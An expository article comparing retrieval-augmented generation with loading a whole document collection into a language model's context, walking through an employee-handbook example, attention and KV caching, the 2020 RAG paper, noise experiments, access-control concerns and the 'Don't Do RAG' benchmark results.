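# Retrieval-augmented generation versus preloaded context for grounding language-model answers

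## What grounding is, and two ways to give a model source text

Grounding means giving a language model source text and having it base its answer on that text. A language model is a program that continues text. Without documents, it can answer a question only from what it learned in training. Grounding matters when the answer has to come from particular sources, such as a company's policies or this morning's news.

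There are two main ways to ground a model's answers in source text. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches the collection when a question arrives and gives the model only the passages it finds. With preloaded context, the model gets the whole collection without a search. Either way, the model answers from the text it is given. The disagreement is over how much text to provide and what should choose it.

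### Why a model errs without source text

Models read and write in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. As a rule of thumb, 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*. Training adjusts the model's parameters, usually billions of numbers, until the model predicts the next token well across a huge amount of text. The model learns facts as a by-product of this training. If thousands of documents name Canberra as the capital of Australia, "Canberra" becomes the most likely continuation of a sentence about that capital. Researchers call what a model can produce this way, without being given any text to draw on, its parametric knowledge.

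This tends to go wrong with facts that are private, rare or recent. A private fact, like one firm's rule on unused leave, normally never appeared in the training text. A rare fact may have appeared on only two or three web pages, so the model learns it weakly and may give a similar, more common fact instead. A recent fact may postdate the training text, which stops at a date called the knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for all four current Claude models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's description of that model, gives April 30, 2026. So as of early December 2026, these models have no training text on the last five to seven months. The official date is also only a rough guide. Pęzik and colleagues at the University of Łódź found that the point up to which a model reliably covers events often differs by subject.

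Michael Cacioli and colleagues measured the problem in 2025. They wrote 363 questions based on an older and a newer version of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 treatment guidelines. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2, whose cutoffs fell before the newer version, answered 76% and 35% correctly. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which had later cutoffs, both scored above 90%. All four models are now old. The later two were also better models in general, so the gap probably overstates the effect of the cutoff.

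A language model computes a likely next token whether or not its training text covered the subject. If asked about the leave policy of a firm it has no information on, it will probably describe a typical leave policy, in the same assured tone it uses for everything else. Developers can train a model to abstain, which means declining to answer when the evidence is missing. Abstaining is better than guessing, but it doesn't tell an employee how many days of leave she has.

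Training the model further on the missing facts is an alternative, but it costs far more than supplying a document, has to be repeated whenever the facts change, and can make the model lose things it had already learned. Grounding leaves the parameters unchanged. The model still needs its parametric knowledge, for example to recognize that "holiday" and "annual leave" mean the same thing.

### Two senses of hallucination

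People use "hallucination" to mean either a confident statement that is false or one that the supplied text does not support. Faithfulness is agreement between an answer and the supplied text, so an answer can be faithful even if the text is false.

Suppose a company cuts the amount of unused leave staff can carry into the next year from ten days to five, but nobody replaces the old handbook on the server. An employee asks the company's chatbot about the limit, and the model reads the old handbook and answers "ten days", which is faithful to the handbook but wrong. If the model had answered "five days" because five is a common figure in its training text, the answer would be correct, but the handbook wouldn't support it. A grader who has only the old handbook would pass the first answer and mark the second as a hallucination, while a grader who has only the current policy would do the reverse.

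Grounding directly addresses unfaithfulness by giving the model source text to follow. It helps with falsehood only to the extent that the documents are correct and up to date. A reported "hallucination rate" therefore means little unless readers know whether the testers counted unfaithful answers or false ones.

It can also be hard to judge whether a source supports an answer. In 2024 Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above its search results, included the statement that the United States has had one Muslim president, Barack Hussein Obama. The statement was based on a chapter titled "Barack Hussein Obama: America's First Muslim President?" in a book on religion and American politics. Nearly all the words match, so a checker that counted overlapping words would have accepted the answer. But the title is a rhetorical question, not an assertion, and Obama is a Christian,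 so the answer was a hallucination in both senses.

### One question through a retrieval system

This time, the handbook is the current edition and has 150 pages. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, or 400 tokens a page, so the handbook is about 60,000 tokens long. An employee types, "How many days of unused leave can I take into next year?"

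Much of the work in RAG happens before she asks her question. Software first splits the handbook into chunks, which are short stretches of text indexed and retrieved as single units. At 300 tokens each, there are 200 chunks. The crudest method cuts every 300 tokens regardless of content, so one chunk may end with the five-day limit and the next may begin "This limit does not apply to part-time staff", with no sign of which limit. Better splitters break at headings and paragraphs, or where the subject changes, and many let neighbouring chunks overlap a little. A small chunk isolates a rule but can lose the sentence that explains it, while a large one brings in unrelated text.

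Next, a second model, usually much smaller than the one that will write the answer, converts each chunk into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often a thousand or so. The embedding model is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. An index stores the embeddings. When the question comes in, the embedding model converts it the same way, and the software scores every chunk against it. A common score is the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

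$$\text{score}(q,c) = q_1c_1 + q_2c_2 + \dots + q_dc_d$$

Here $q$ is the question's embedding, $c$ is the chunk's, and $d$ is the length of the lists. If the lists had two numbers instead of a thousand, the question might be (0.8, 0.6) and the chunk on carrying over leave might be (0.6, 0.8), for a score of 0.96. A chunk on the yearly leave allowance, at (1, 0), scores 0.80. One on parking permits, at (−0.6, 0.8), scores 0. For 200 chunks, the software can compute every score. For many millions, it uses approximate methods that skip most of the comparisons and occasionally miss a good match. Some systems also run an ordinary keyword search, because embeddings can blur exact strings such as form numbers.

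The retriever then returns the k chunks with the highest scores, called the top-k. If k is 5, the model gets 1,500 tokens, one fortieth of the handbook, followed by the question and an instruction to answer from the passages. It writes "up to five days", and the software can show which chunk the answer came from. Patrick Lewis and colleagues named the method in 2020, and the basic sequence is still the same, though the parts have improved a great deal.

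The other 195 chunks never reach the model. If the employee works part-time and the exception for part-time staff ranked ninth, the prompt (the text that goes to the model) may contain no sign that an exception exists. The answer would then be faithful to the supplied text but wrong for her.

### The same question with the handbook preloaded

Preloading skips chunking, embedding and ranking. The operator puts all 60,000 tokens of the handbook into the prompt, followed by the question. The prompt then includes the exception for part-time staff, wherever it appears in the handbook, but also unrelated material such as the section on parking permits, so the model has to select the relevant text itself.

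Almost all current language models are transformers, and a transformer selects by a mechanism called attention. The model passes the text through a stack of layers. In an attention layer it computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, again by dot product, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights. For the token at position $t$:

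$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{i \le t} w_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad w_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

The symbols $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the query, key and value, and $d$ is the length of a key. Attention is rather like the retriever's search, but it works on single tokens and is repeated many times. It also has no hard cutoff at the fifth-best match, so every earlier token gets some weight, though for most of them it may be close to zero.

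The model has to run the whole input through these layers before it can write the first token of the answer. This stage, called prefill, accounts for much of the time to first token, the delay between sending a question and seeing the answer begin. After prefill, the model writes one token at a time. Prefill on the full handbook covers 40 times as many tokens as prefill on five chunks. In standard attention, the number of query-key comparisons grows with the square of the input length, so that part of the work is about 1,600 times as large. The rest of the work grows in proportion to the length.

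The model doesn't have to process the whole handbook again for every question. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if the handbook comes before the question, the handbook's keys and values are the same for every question. The model already stores them in what is called the KV cache while it writes an answer, because each new token needs them. An operator can keep this cache after the answer is finished and load it for the next employee, so that the model only has to process the new question. Engineers call this cache-augmented generation (CAG). Sending the whole handbook each time is called long-context prompting.

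The handbook has to come before the question because each token's keys and values depend on the text before it. If the question came first, the handbook's keys and values would depend on that question and would be useless for the next one. For the same reason, an edit on page 3 invalidates the cache from that point onward, even if the remaining 147 pages are unchanged. The cache holds keys and values for the full handbook, not a summary, and takes up far more memory than the text does.

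Some providers now cache automatically. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe automatic caching, with a minimum of 4,096 tokens, for Gemini 4 Neon for cyber, a Google model for defensive security work. The handbook would easily meet that minimum, but the five retrieved chunks would not, and they would usually change with each question anyway.

### How much text fits

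The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take in at once, and it sets a hard limit on preloading. In late 2026 the leading developers have nearly all settled at about a million:

- Anthropic gives 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which covers its range from the most capable model to the cheapest.
- OpenAI gives 1,050,000 for GPT-6 Astra, with at most 922,000 of input. The remaining 128,000 match the longest answer the model can write. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory, has the same figures.
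- Google Cloud gives a limit of 1,048,576 for Gemini 4 Neon for cyber. AI Toolbox, a third-party site, lists the same number for the general-purpose Gemini 4 Carbon.

Some models and chat subscriptions have limits below a million tokens. Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, has a limit of 200,000, according to Anthropic. *Gemma 4 31B*, Google DeepMind's description of a model that anyone can download and run, lists a limit of 256,000. Chat subscriptions can have their own limits, and Anthropic allows chat subscribers 500,000 tokens with Claude Fable 5.

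At 400 tokens a page, a million tokens is about 2,500 pages. A window that size would hold the example handbook 16 times, and even the smallest of these windows would hold it three times. A company archive of 100,000 pages would take 40 million tokens, or about 40 million-token windows, so the system would have to select which pages to give the model. The choice between retrieval and preloading therefore exists only for collections of up to a few thousand pages, which still includes many handbooks, contracts, manuals and codebases.

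### Points in dispute

For collections of that size, people who build these systems disagree about nearly every practical consequence of the choice. Retrieval can miss a passage, especially when the answer depends on two rules in different chapters, and it is unclear how often good retrievers still do. Preloading supplies every passage, but a model may fail to use a sentence in the middle of 60,000 tokens. Which method gives more correct answers depends on the balance between these failures, and that balance may shift as models improve. Cost depends on how many people ask about the same text before it changes, because a cache saves money only when it is reused. Builders also disagree about how much either method reduces hallucination, in either sense, and about which copes better when a source goes out of date, contradicts another, or contains something false that an outsider planted. Many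 builders combine the two methods.

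## The case for retrieving text when a question arrives

Researchers first argued for retrieval when preloading was hardly possible. In 2020 most language models could read only a few pages at a time, so the alternative to searching a large collection was to rely on what the model had learned in training. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) tested retrieval against that alternative. The system it describes is outdated, but the reasons for building it still make up much of the case for retrieval.

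### The 2020 system

Lewis and colleagues wanted a system whose knowledge people could read and edit. It is very hard to find and change the parameters that make a model name a certain person as president of Peru. The team therefore divided the system's knowledge between an ordinary language model, which they called its parametric memory, and a searchable copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, which they called its non-parametric memory.

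"Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks" describes a system that searches Wikipedia, cut into about 21 million chunks of 100 words. The retriever used two versions of BERT, a 2018 Google model that turns text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, rather than generating text. One version computed an embedding for every chunk in advance, and the other computed one for each question. A chunk's score was the dot product of its embedding and the question's. The index took up about 100 gigabytes of memory, or 36 after compression. Both versions of BERT came from Dense Passage Retriever (DPR), an earlier system that several of the same researchers had trained to find passages containing the answers to trivia and search-engine questions.

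A second model, BART, took the question joined to a retrieved chunk as input and generated the answer. BART had 406 million parameters and the whole system had 626 million, which is small by current standards.

The team then trained the question encoder and BART together on question-answer pairs, without labelling which chunk the system should have retrieved. Instead, when a chunk raised the probability BART gave to the correct answer, training adjusted the question encoder so that the chunk would score higher. The team did not update the chunk encoder, because that would have meant repeatedly recomputing the index.

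Training of this kind can fail. In early trials on tasks such as story writing, the retriever ended up returning the same chunks for every input. BART learned to ignore them, and the system did no better than BART alone.

### Two ways to combine passages

Current systems usually put all the retrieved chunks into one prompt, and the model's attention combines them. The 2020 system used BART, which could take in only about a thousand tokens, or roughly seven of these chunks. BART read each chunk separately, and a formula combined the results.

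The first step turns the retriever's scores into weights that add up to one. For a question $x$ and a chunk $z$ with score $s(x,z)$, the weight is

$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s(x,z))}{\sum_{z'} \exp(s(x,z'))}$$

where the sum runs over the top-k chunks. The weight works like a probability that this chunk is the right one to answer from.

Lewis and colleagues tried two ways of using the weights. RAG-Sequence assumes that one chunk supports the whole answer. It computes the probability of the complete answer $y$ under each chunk and then takes the weighted average:

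$$p_{\text{Sequence}}(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

Here $y_i$ is the answer's $i$th token, $y_{1:i-1}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $N$ is the length of the answer. RAG-Token takes the average at every token instead, so different chunks can support different parts of the answer:

$$p_{\text{Token}}(y \mid x) \approx \prod_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\, p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

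The two formulas differ only in the order of the sum and the product, but this can change the result a lot. In one of the paper's examples, the system receives the word "Hemingway" and has to write a quiz clue about him. One retrieved chunk mentions *A Farewell to Arms* and another mentions *The Sun Also Rises*. Suppose these are the only two chunks and the first one's score is 0.4 higher. Since $e^{0.4}$ is about 1.5, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose also that each title is a single token, and that BART gives the titles these (invented) probabilities:

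| Next token | After reading the *Farewell* chunk (weight 0.6) | After reading the *Sun* chunk (weight 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| *The Sun Also Rises* | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| then *A Farewell to Arms* | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The probability of a clue that names both books is then

$$\text{RAG-Sequence: } 0.6(0.1 \times 0.9) + 0.4(0.8 \times 0.2) = 0.118$$

$$\text{RAG-Token: } (0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.8)(0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2) = 0.236$$

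RAG-Token makes this clue twice as likely, because neither chunk supports both titles. RAG-Sequence does better when one chunk supports everything. If both tokens have a probability of 0.9 under the first chunk and 0.1 under the second, RAG-Sequence gives 0.490 and RAG-Token gives 0.336, because RAG-Token mixes in the unhelpful chunk at every step. The team's tests fit this pattern. RAG-Token did better on quiz clues, which often join two facts, and RAG-Sequence did slightly better on most sets of short factual questions.

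The team also checked which chunk the real system was relying on as it wrote the Hemingway clue. The chunk about *The Sun Also Rises* dominated when the system wrote "Sun", but its influence faded straight afterwards. BART could complete the title from just the words "The Sun" with no retrieval, so the retrieved text had steered the model towards a book it had already learned about.

### What the 2020 tests found

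The main tests used short factual questions with no document attached. One set, Natural Questions, consists of queries people typed into Google. The score is exact match, the percentage of answers that are identical to an accepted answer, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles.

RAG-Sequence scored 44.5 on Natural Questions, compared with 41.5 for DPR's own question-answering system, which copies a phrase out of a retrieved passage. Among closed-book systems, which answer without looking anything up, the best scored 36.6. It was a version of Google's T5 with 11 billion parameters, nearly 18 times as many as the whole RAG system. The T5 closest in size to RAG scored 28.9.

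The margin was narrower on the WebQuestions set, where the better RAG variant scored 45.5 and the large T5 scored 44.7. On the standard test questions from TriviaQA, DPR beat RAG by 57.9 to 56.8.

The follow-up paper *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) suggests that the overall scores understated what retrieval added. About a third of the test questions in Natural Questions were paraphrases of training questions, so a system could get them right by remembering the answers. On those questions, T5 scored 77.2 and RAG 70.7. RAG led by 34.9 to 22.2 on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and by 24.8 to 9.4 when the answers were new too. Retrieval therefore helped most where memory was least useful, though RAG still got only about a quarter of the wholly new questions right.

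The search method mattered a great deal. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their retriever with BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by shared words, RAG-Sequence fell from 44.0 to 31.8 on the Natural Questions development set. Keeping the embeddings but not training the question encoder further gave 41.2. BM25 was slightly better on one task, checking claims against Wikipedia. The team thought this was because such claims tend to revolve around names.

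RAG also answered 11.8% of questions correctly when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, where a system that can only copy phrases would score zero. Lewis and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a passage may give clues to an answer without stating it, and BART can fill gaps from its parametric knowledge. It is also a drawback for grounding, because the supplied text doesn't support an answer that came from BART's parametric knowledge.

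The team tested longer writing with *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show in which contestants hear a statement and have to name the thing it describes. RAG-Token and plain BART each wrote clues for the same answers, and people who were free to look things up compared 452 pairs. They judged RAG more factual in 42.7% of pairs and BART in 7.1%. Both were good in 11.7% and both poor in 17.7%, and the evaluators reached no majority on the rest. (The paper's text says that both were factual in 17% of cases, but only the 11.7% in its table makes the shares add up to 100%.) For the answer "Washington", BART wrote that the state has the most counties in the US, which is false. RAG wrote that it is the only state named after a president. Retrieval clearly reduced false statements here, but it did not eliminate poor clues.

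The last experiment is closest to a present-day argument. The team listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and built a second index from Wikipedia as it was in December 2016. Then they asked the same trained model who held each office.

| | Correct about the leaders of 2016 | Correct about the leaders of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| With the 2016 index | 70% | 4% |
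| With the 2018 index | 12% | 68% |

The parameters were identical in all four cases, so the index accounts for the difference. The 12% is higher than the 4% probably because a 2018 encyclopedia still mentions former presidents, while a 2016 one doesn't show who succeeded them, so a correct answer would be luck. Even with the right index, the system got about three in ten of these simple questions wrong.

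### What the paper left untested

All of these experiments compared retrieval with no retrieval, or one kind of retrieval with another. None compared retrieval with giving the model the full text. That was hardly feasible, because the 21 million chunks contain 2.1 billion words, or about 3 billion tokens, and BART could process only a thousand tokens at once.

The models were also small, and the team trained them separately for most tasks. The version that answered Natural Questions was trained on about 79,000 similar questions. Operators today normally use a far larger general-purpose model without further training and put the passages in its prompt. A larger model has more knowledge stored in its parameters and can make better use of the passages, so the 2020 scores don't show how much retrieval adds now.

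The paper does show that a model that looks facts up can outperform a much larger one that relies on what it learned in training. Whether selecting passages works better than giving the model the full text is a separate question, which became practical to test only when context windows grew. Recent defences of retrieval mix arguments about the two questions. Some of these arguments support grounding of any kind, so they apply equally well to a preloaded handbook.

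### Collections larger than any window

The strongest argument for retrieval is about size. *CRAwLeR* (2026), a paper on searching legal texts, argues that the collections people need to search may be far larger than even the largest context windows, and that tests of long-context models as search tools have used fairly small inputs.

Some of these collections would fill thousands of context windows. OpenScholar, a system built by the research institute Ai2 and the University of Washington, answers scientific questions by searching 45 million published papers, according to Ai2's *Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval-augmented LMs* (2026). If each paper were only 1,000 tokens long, little more than an abstract and an introduction, the collection would fill 45,000 windows of a million tokens each. The smaller 2020 Wikipedia index would fill about 3,000.

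Larger windows would help, but not enough. Meta's Llama 4 Scout has a claimed window of ten million tokens, although independent tests suggest its recall gets worse beyond one million, according to aicentral's newsletter article *The million token models*. A ten-million-token window would still hold only a three-hundredth of that Wikipedia index. In hamel.dev's *I don’t use RAG, I just retrieve documents*, the developer Ben Clavié argues that declaring retrieval dead because windows are growing is like declaring hard drives dead in 1999 because 512-megabyte memory sticks were on the way. He adds that many company collections are larger than ten million tokens.

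Collections of that size therefore need retrieval, though this argument doesn't apply to the example handbook. The retrieved text doesn't have to be five short chunks. A system could search for the right three manuals and then load all three in full.

### Changing the text without retraining

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that use tools and carry out tasks, recommends retrieval mainly when a task depends on specific facts, the subject changes quickly, users need citations, or the answer has to follow an approved source, such as a company's internal wiki. *Improving Contextual Retrieval for Long Documents using Semantic Chunking* (2026) still uses the 2020 terms "parametric" and "non-parametric" memory, and argues that searching an index can make up for outdated training.

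The index swap is good evidence for this, but it shows an advantage over retraining, not over preloading. An operator who preloads a handbook can also replace it with the new edition. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a review from a joint laboratory of Alibaba and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, lists knowledge cutoffs among the weaknesses of long-context models. This isn't convincing as a point against preloading, because a model with a long window can read this morning's news as well as any other model can, if somebody puts it in the prompt.

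That proviso contains a better argument for retrieval. Somebody can decide in advance what to load from one handbook, but when questions concern the news, financial markets or new regulations, which are Wang and colleagues' examples, nobody knows which of today's documents matter until the question arrives, so the system has to retrieve them then.

A narrower advantage of retrieval is that updates take less computation. When a rule in a handbook changes, a retrieval system has to compute new embeddings only for the chunks that changed, whereas a stored KV cache has to be recomputed from the edited passage to the end of the text. This advantage matters more when the text changes often.

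### Passages that people can inspect

Lewis and colleagues stressed that their index was plain text, so people could read what the system had retrieved and correct it by editing the document. Defenders of retrieval still value this highly, particularly in work where someone has to check the answer.

OpenScholar is a recent example. Nature Asia's *Improving AI-guided reviews of scientific literature* (2026), a press release on the study, reports that GPT-4o made up citations around 78 to 90% of the time, while OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts. OpenScholar also gave more correct answers than GPT-4o, but by a much smaller margin of 6.1%. The larger gain was therefore in readers' ability to trace claims to real papers. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the comparison was again with a model that lacked the documents.

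A model with the whole handbook in its context can also cite its sources, by quoting a sentence or giving a page number, but retrieval leaves a checker less to read. If an employee complains that she got the wrong answer about unused leave, an engineer can read the five retrieved chunks in a couple of minutes. If the exception for part-time staff isn't in them, the retriever failed to find it; otherwise, the model failed to use it. With a preloaded handbook, the engineer knows the exception was somewhere in the 60,000 tokens of context, but has to search the handbook to find out what the answer should have been.

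Neither method gives a full record of where an answer came from. The chunks show what text the model was given, but the model can still answer from what it learned in training. BART must sometimes have done this when it answered correctly without a supporting passage.

### Showing each user only permitted text

Many collections contain text that only some people may read. A company's files might include managers' salaries, which are restricted, alongside a leave policy that all staff can read. A retrieval system can check the permissions of the employee asking and remove forbidden chunks before the model receives anything, so the model can't reveal a salary from those chunks.

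Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) make the strictest version of this case in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*. They work at Microsoft, which sells a product based on the research, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They argue that instructing a model to keep secrets, or filtering its answers afterwards, only makes a leak less likely. To prevent leaks reliably, they say, a system must ensure that everyone involved in an exchange, not only the person typing, has permission to see all the text that goes into it. If an assistant drafts Alice's reply to Bob, for example, the system has to check Bob's permissions too, because he will read the result.

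Their rule for a model trained further on company documents is that only people cleared for every one of those documents may use it. They don't discuss cached handbooks, but the same reasoning seems to limit a preloaded context shared by all staff to what all of them may read. An operator could easily prepare separate contexts for two groups with different permissions, but doing so for two hundred groups would be much less attractive.

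Filtering at retrieval does not fully prevent leaks. *Permit* (2026), which proposes a way to enforce permissions inside the model, notes that information can still leak through retrieval errors or when a model pieces together a secret from permitted fragments. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that checking who the user is before the search is no longer enough. Some documents mix open and secret material, so a system may also need to remove individual names or figures.

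### Less text to distract the model

The last argument is that unneeded text makes answers worse. If so, retrieval would be useful even for a handbook that fits easily in the context window. In *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) say that removing irrelevant and misleading text is becoming the main problem in information retrieval for language models.

They tested this on 500 items from Natural Questions. Each item had 100 passages retrieved by DPR, with labels marking which were useful evidence. They then varied the proportion of useful passages to the others, which they call noise.

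| Useful passages | Noise passages | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 61.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 47.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 51.4% |
| 3 | 7 | 41.8% |
| 1 | 9 | 26.6% |
| none | none | 23.6% |
| none | noise only | 8.0% |

Giving the model one useful passage among nine others was barely better than giving it no passages, and giving it only noise was far worse. The order of the passages mattered much less. In a second run, the score was 43.2% with one useful passage alone and fell to between 22.2% and 26.6% when nine noise passages were added, depending on the useful passage's position.

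These effects are large, but the model was LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a small one from 2023, and we can't assume that current models lose as much. The experiment is also a poor test of preloading, because the noise consisted of passages that a retriever had picked as good matches for the question. Dai and colleagues point out that such near misses are especially misleading. A preloaded handbook contains mostly text like the section on parking permits, which a model is less likely to mistake for an answer about leave. So the experiment shows the harm done by poor retrieval at least as clearly as the harm done by a long context.

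*MegaMem* (2026), which describes a retrieval system for very large collections, argues that a model with a million-token window may not use a million tokens reliably, because performance still depends on the length of the input, the position of the evidence and the presence of distracting text. The studies it cites for this date from 2023 and 2024, so they too mostly concern models that newer ones have replaced.

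Defenders of retrieval also have to address a trade-off that Wang and colleagues describe between recall, the share of the needed passages that the retriever returns, and precision, the share of returned passages that are relevant. If the operator raises k from 5 to 20, the chunks are more likely to include the exception for part-time staff, but they are also likely to include about fifteen irrelevant ones. Keeping k low gives the model less irrelevant text to distract it but makes it more likely to miss something it needs. Keeping the text short therefore helps only when the retriever ranks the right chunks near the top.

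### What defenders concede

Wang and colleagues defend retrieval but spend much of their review criticizing it. They think its advantages have shrunk as models have improved. They complain that researchers often add retrieval and report a gain without checking whether the model could already answer the questions without it. They cite a 2023 system that searched only when it seemed necessary and made about 40% fewer retrieval calls on Natural Questions with no loss of accuracy.

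They also doubt that similarity is a good guide to useful passages when a question takes some thought. Their example is "If gravity were 10× stronger, how would architectural design evolve?" A retriever may return passages on ordinary gravity, which match the wording but do little to answer the question. And if a retrieved passage is false, a model will often repeat it. Even PubMed, the main database of medical research, includes some fraudulent papers.

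They conclude that retrieval remains most useful for specialist, private and fast-changing knowledge. They expect it to do better than a long context when the evidence sits in a few places and the retriever can find them, but favour the long context when the evidence is spread evenly across many documents. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025), which tests simple retrieval systems that keep chunks in their original order, also calls the two approaches complementary in many real uses.

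## The case for loading the whole collection in advance

A retriever can miss the chunk that an answer depends on, such as the exception for part-time staff in an employee handbook. If the whole handbook fits in the model's context, preloading it avoids this error because there is no retrieval step.

### The premises of the argument

The argument for preloading depends on three conditions. The collection has to fit in the context window, the model has to be able to use any sentence in it, and the computation needed to process so much text has to be spread over many questions. If all three hold, a retriever adds little except the risk of leaving out something important and the work of maintaining an index and an embedding model.

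It is easy to check whether a collection fits in the context window, but collections grow, and once one no longer fits, the system has to choose which documents to load. *Enhancing Cache-Augmented Generation (CAG) with Adaptive Contextual Compression for Scalable Knowledge Integration* (2025) suggests choosing them using logs of past questions, metadata or a rough embedding search. This is still retrieval, but it happens before the question arrives, so the choice is based on less information.

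It is much harder to check whether a model can use everything it is given. *Cartridges at Scale* (Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert, 2026) reports a test of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on questions about fictional patients. The model answered 87.4% correctly when its context held only the relevant patient's records, but 65.5% when it held ten patients' records. Stronger models may lose less accuracy, but fitting text in the window doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well.

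The cost premise can be written as a formula. Suppose that processing the collection costs $P$, that each answer then costs $c$ with the cache, and that an answer from retrieved passages costs $r$. If people ask $n$ questions before the text changes, preloading is cheaper when

$$\frac{P}{n} + c < r$$

More questions shrink $P/n$ towards zero, but they don't reduce $c$, because every new token of an answer must still attend to all 60,000 tokens of the handbook. If that makes $c$ larger than $r$, preloading never becomes cheaper, no matter how many questions people ask.

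The conclusion is also slightly overstated, because a retriever, unlike a shared cache, can filter out text that the person asking isn't allowed to see.

### The "Don't Do RAG" experiment

The best-known test of the argument is *Don't Do RAG* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which proposed preloading under the name "cache-augmented generation". Its method has three phases.

First, the model $M$ processes the document collection $D$ once, and the software stores the resulting KV cache on disk or in memory:

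$$C_{KV} = \text{KV-Encode}(D)$$

When a question $Q$ arrives, the software loads the cache and the model produces the response $R$ from the two together:

$$R = M(Q \mid C_{KV})$$

While answering, the model adds keys and values for the question and the answer to the end of the cache. The last phase removes these, which restores the original cache exactly, so the next question can use it without reloading it from disk.

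Caching therefore changes how much computation an answer takes but not, in principle, its content, because the model works from the same keys and values that it would compute if the operator sent all the documents again. So when Chan and colleagues compare the quality of CAG and RAG answers, they are comparing long-context prompting with retrieval.

They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta with a context window of 128,000 tokens. The questions came from two standard sets, HotpotQA, whose multi-hop questions need facts from two or more places, and SQuAD, whose questions are each about a single passage. For each set, the team built a small, a medium and a large collection. They compared preloading with BM25, the keyword method that did badly in most of the 2020 tests, and with dense retrieval using OpenAI embeddings. Each retriever supplied 1, 3, 5 or 10 passages to the same Llama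 model.

The table gives BERTScores from the first version of the paper, with each retriever at its best setting. Higher scores are better.

| Collection | Documents | Tokens | CAG | Best BM25 | Best dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA small | 16 | 21,000 | 0.7759 | 0.7549 | 0.7516 |
| HotpotQA medium | 32 | 43,000 | 0.7696 | 0.7619 | 0.7464 |
| HotpotQA large | 64 | 85,000 | 0.7527 | 0.7495 | 0.7426 |
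| SQuAD small | 3 | 21,000 | 0.8265 | 0.8191 | 0.8035 |
| SQuAD medium | 4 | 32,000 | 0.7512 | 0.7471 | 0.7350 |
| SQuAD large | 7 | 50,000 | 0.7640 | 0.7548 | 0.7499 |

CAG scored highest on all six collections, but only by 0.003 to 0.021. The paper's text says that dense retrieval did better than BM25, although BM25's best score is higher in every row. The table above leaves out two results that look like a mistake. On the small HotpotQA collection, BM25 scored 0.0673 with both one passage and three, about a tenth of every other score.

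The team revised the paper in February 2025, and the new figures are less favourable to CAG. CAG had a clearer lead on the small HotpotQA collection, scoring 0.7951 against 0.7676 for the best retriever, but it lost on the large one, scoring 0.7407 against 0.7535 for BM25 with five passages. From the small collection to the large, CAG's score fell by 0.054 and the best retriever's by only 0.014. The questions differ between collections, so harder questions may explain some of the fall, but they would have hurt both methods. The rest more likely came from this model already having trouble with 85,000 tokens.

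### What BERTScore measures

None of these scores is a percentage of correct answers. BERTScore measures how much an answer resembles the accepted one. BERT, the Google model that the 2020 retriever also used, turns each token of both answers into an embedding. The software then pairs every token with its closest match in the other answer and averages the similarities. If $a_i$ are the embeddings of the accepted answer's tokens and $b_j$ those of the model's answer, scaled to length one, then

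$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_i \max_j a_i \cdot b_j, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{1}{|b|}\sum_j \max_i a_i \cdot b_j$$

Here $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the numbers of tokens in the two answers. The usual overall score, F1, is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum.

Suppose the accepted answer is "five days" and the model writes "ten days". The word "days" matches exactly, and BERT gives "ten" and "five" similar embeddings because people use them in similar sentences, so the wrong answer gets a high score. "Staff may carry over up to five days of unused leave" is right, but its precision is lower because most of its words have no close match in the accepted answer. A difference of 0.01 could easily come from one system writing shorter answers than the other, so we can't infer from it whether CAG got more questions right, or how many more.

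### Speed, and the size of the test

The timing results are much clearer. On the large HotpotQA collection, the revised paper reports 2.26 seconds per answer with the cache and 92.08 seconds when the model had to process the same text again, so the cache was about 40 times faster. On the small collection, the first version reports 0.85 and 9.25 seconds. The cached times rise with the size of the collection because the model must compare each new token with more keys.

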